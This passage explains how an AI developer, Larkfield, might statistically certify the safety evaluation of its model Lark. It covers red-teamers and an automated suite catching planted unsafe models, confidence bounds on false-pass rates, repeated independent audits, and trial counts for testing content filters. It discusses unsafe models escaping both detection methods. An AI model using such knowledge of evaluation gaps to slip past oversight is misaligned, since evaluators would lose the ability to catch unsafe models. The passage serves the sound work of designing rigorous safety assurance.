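Larkfield then proposes using both together, with a pass only if Lark passes each. In a trial on 100 unsafe planted models, the red-teamers miss five and the suite catches four of those, so the combination misses one. With so few models, the true false-pass rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%, which is above the limit of about 2.5% for this combination. The evaluators build 300 more models and find the same proportions. Four misses in 400 put the upper bound at about 2.3%, so the combination qualifies. Building 400 models is expensive, but other developers can use the same result, so it makes sense for them to share the cost.

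Suppose Larkfield ends the first firm's audit after two weeks, citing a clash of personalities. The reviewer counts this as a fail. If a second firm then passes Lark, and the combination's false-pass rate is 2.5%, confidence is still only about 94%. A pass from a third firm would raise it to 99.8% if the firms' errors were independent. A developer with a safe model and bad luck can therefore recover, but it has to pay for two more audits, and the reviewer sees all three.

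To test the claim that the filters fail in under 1% of serious attempts, the assigned firm uses attacks from a private collection. The reviewer splits the allowed 0.7% doubt equally between the possibility that those attacks don't resemble real ones and the possibility that the filters pass by luck. Keeping the second possibility within its half requires 563 trials without a failure if people read every answer, or 940 with Larkfield's automated judge.

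The combination doesn't qualify if the reviewer believes that more than about 2.5% of unsafe models would escape both methods in a way nobody thought to plant, regardless of the results of the trial on 400 models. Larkfield can then look for a different kind of evidence or fall back on the narrower release to vetted security firms.
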